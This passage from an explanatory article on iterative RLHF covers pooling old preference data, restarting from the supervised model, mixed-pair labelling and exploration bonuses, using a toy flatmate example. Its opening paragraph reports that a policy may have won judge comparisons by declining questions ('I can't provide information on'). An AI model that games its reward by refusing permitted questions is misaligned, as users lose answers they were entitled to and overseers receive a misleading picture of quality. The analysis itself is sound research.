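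The researchers also did not measure the diversity of the responses. In three of the ten examples they print, the more successful version of FPO begins its answer with "I can't provide information on". The judge's instructions penalised confident false statements, so a policy could have won more comparisons by declining more questions, which would have made its responses less diverse.

### Keeping old comparisons

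Both studies favour keeping old data, and the flatmate example suggests why. Suppose the first 1,000 pairs came from the reference policy, so that about 222 of them compare A with B, and every later pair compares A with itself. A reward model trained only on the latest pairs learns nothing about which is better. Pooling all the pairs keeps the 222 useful comparisons, and the later pairs do not counteract them. After four rounds, a set of 1,000 pairs drawn equally from each round would still contain about 56 comparisons of A with B, enough to estimate B's two-point lead with a standard error of about 0.4.

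Keeping old comparisons makes the training set grow every round. Over four rounds of 1,000 new pairs each, the reward models would process 10,000 comparisons in total, compared with 4,000 if each trained only on the latest data. Old comparisons can also preserve mistakes, such as the overrating of therapy that the reward model learned from other prompts. Neither study tests what happens when labelling instructions change between rounds, since the preferences in both stayed fixed.

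If there isn't enough storage or training time to pool all the data, the neural-network simulation suggests keeping some responses from every stage of the loop. Extending the window of recent responses may add very little variety.

### Restarting from the supervised model

Restarting has been common practice since early on. Wolf and colleagues note that the Anthropic team running weekly rounds in 2022 started each new policy from the supervised model. The main benefit is that the policy can respond to a corrected reward model. Suppose that, after training on new labels, the reward model gives A, B and C their true scores of 1, 3 and 0. A collapsed policy produces B 0.0045% of the time, so by the earlier slope formula, B's parameter rises at a rate of only 0.00009, ignoring the KL penalty. Starting from the reference policy, the rate is 0.56, about 6,000 times faster.

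Restarting cannot correct the reward model, so if A still scored above B, the new policy would collapse onto A again. The reference policy also has to go back to the supervised model, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Restarting from the supervised model discards a round of training that developers then have to repeat. Wolf and colleagues add that it limits how far the policy can improve, since each round has to make all its progress from the supervised model. An intermediate starting point saves some of that work, but the badly over-optimised seeds in their experiments suggest using one only after checking that the last policy is sound.

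### Labelling responses the policy no longer gives

Pooling helps only if the old data contain the right comparisons. If they do not, developers can sample new pairs from the reference policy or an older policy and pay to have them labeled. The next table shows how many of 1,000 new pairs sampled from each policy would compare A with B if the current policy produces A almost every time and the reference policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time.

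| Source of the 1,000 pairs | Pairs comparing A with B |
|---|---|
| Both responses from the current policy | 0.09 |
| Both from the reference policy | 222 |
| One from each | 333 |
| 900 from the current policy, 100 with one from each | 33 |

Mixed pairs are the most efficient, because one response is nearly always A and the other is B a third of the time. Even the last option would probably correct the ranking, since labellers would choose B in about 29 of the 33 comparisons. It would leave a tenth fewer labels for the current policy's own responses, which would raise the standard errors of estimates based on those labels by about 5%.

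The self-rewarding experiments described earlier also give indirect evidence for mixed pairs, since most of the improvement came from taking rejected responses from the original model. But mixed pairs become less useful as the policy improves. If labellers preferred the current policy's response 99% of the time, about 99 of every 100 mixed pairs would only confirm what the reward model already predicted. Responses from a recent policy would then make closer comparisons than those from the supervised model, as long as the recent policy's responses still varied.

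### Rewarding the policy for exploring

The other approach is to make the current policy produce more varied responses during data collection. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) contrasts *passive* exploration, which relies on the randomness of sampling, with *optimistic* exploration, which adds a bonus for responses whose quality is uncertain. In the flatmate example at β = 0.1, a bonus 0.8 points higher for B than for A would cut A's lead to 0.2. The policy would then produce B about 12% of the time, and 1,000 pairs would include about 210 comparisons of A with B.

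Recent work refines both the sampling and the bonus. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different rule for sampling pairs and proves that *regret*, the total reward lost compared with always using the best policy, grows at most polynomially with the model's parameters. In the flatmate example, the number of pairs that passive sampling needs grows exponentially with the score gap divided by β, so a polynomial limit would be a large improvement if it covers both the score gap and β. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses past data to adjust the bonus, noting that most such methods apply the same bonus to every task.

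A bonus works only if the uncertainty estimate for B reflects that labellers have not tested it. That estimate may be zero if the reward model has generalised confidently from other prompts. The bonus also favours neglected responses whether they are good or bad. C is at least as rare as B in the collapsed policy's data, so labellers would spend some of their time rejecting answers that, like C, change the subject.
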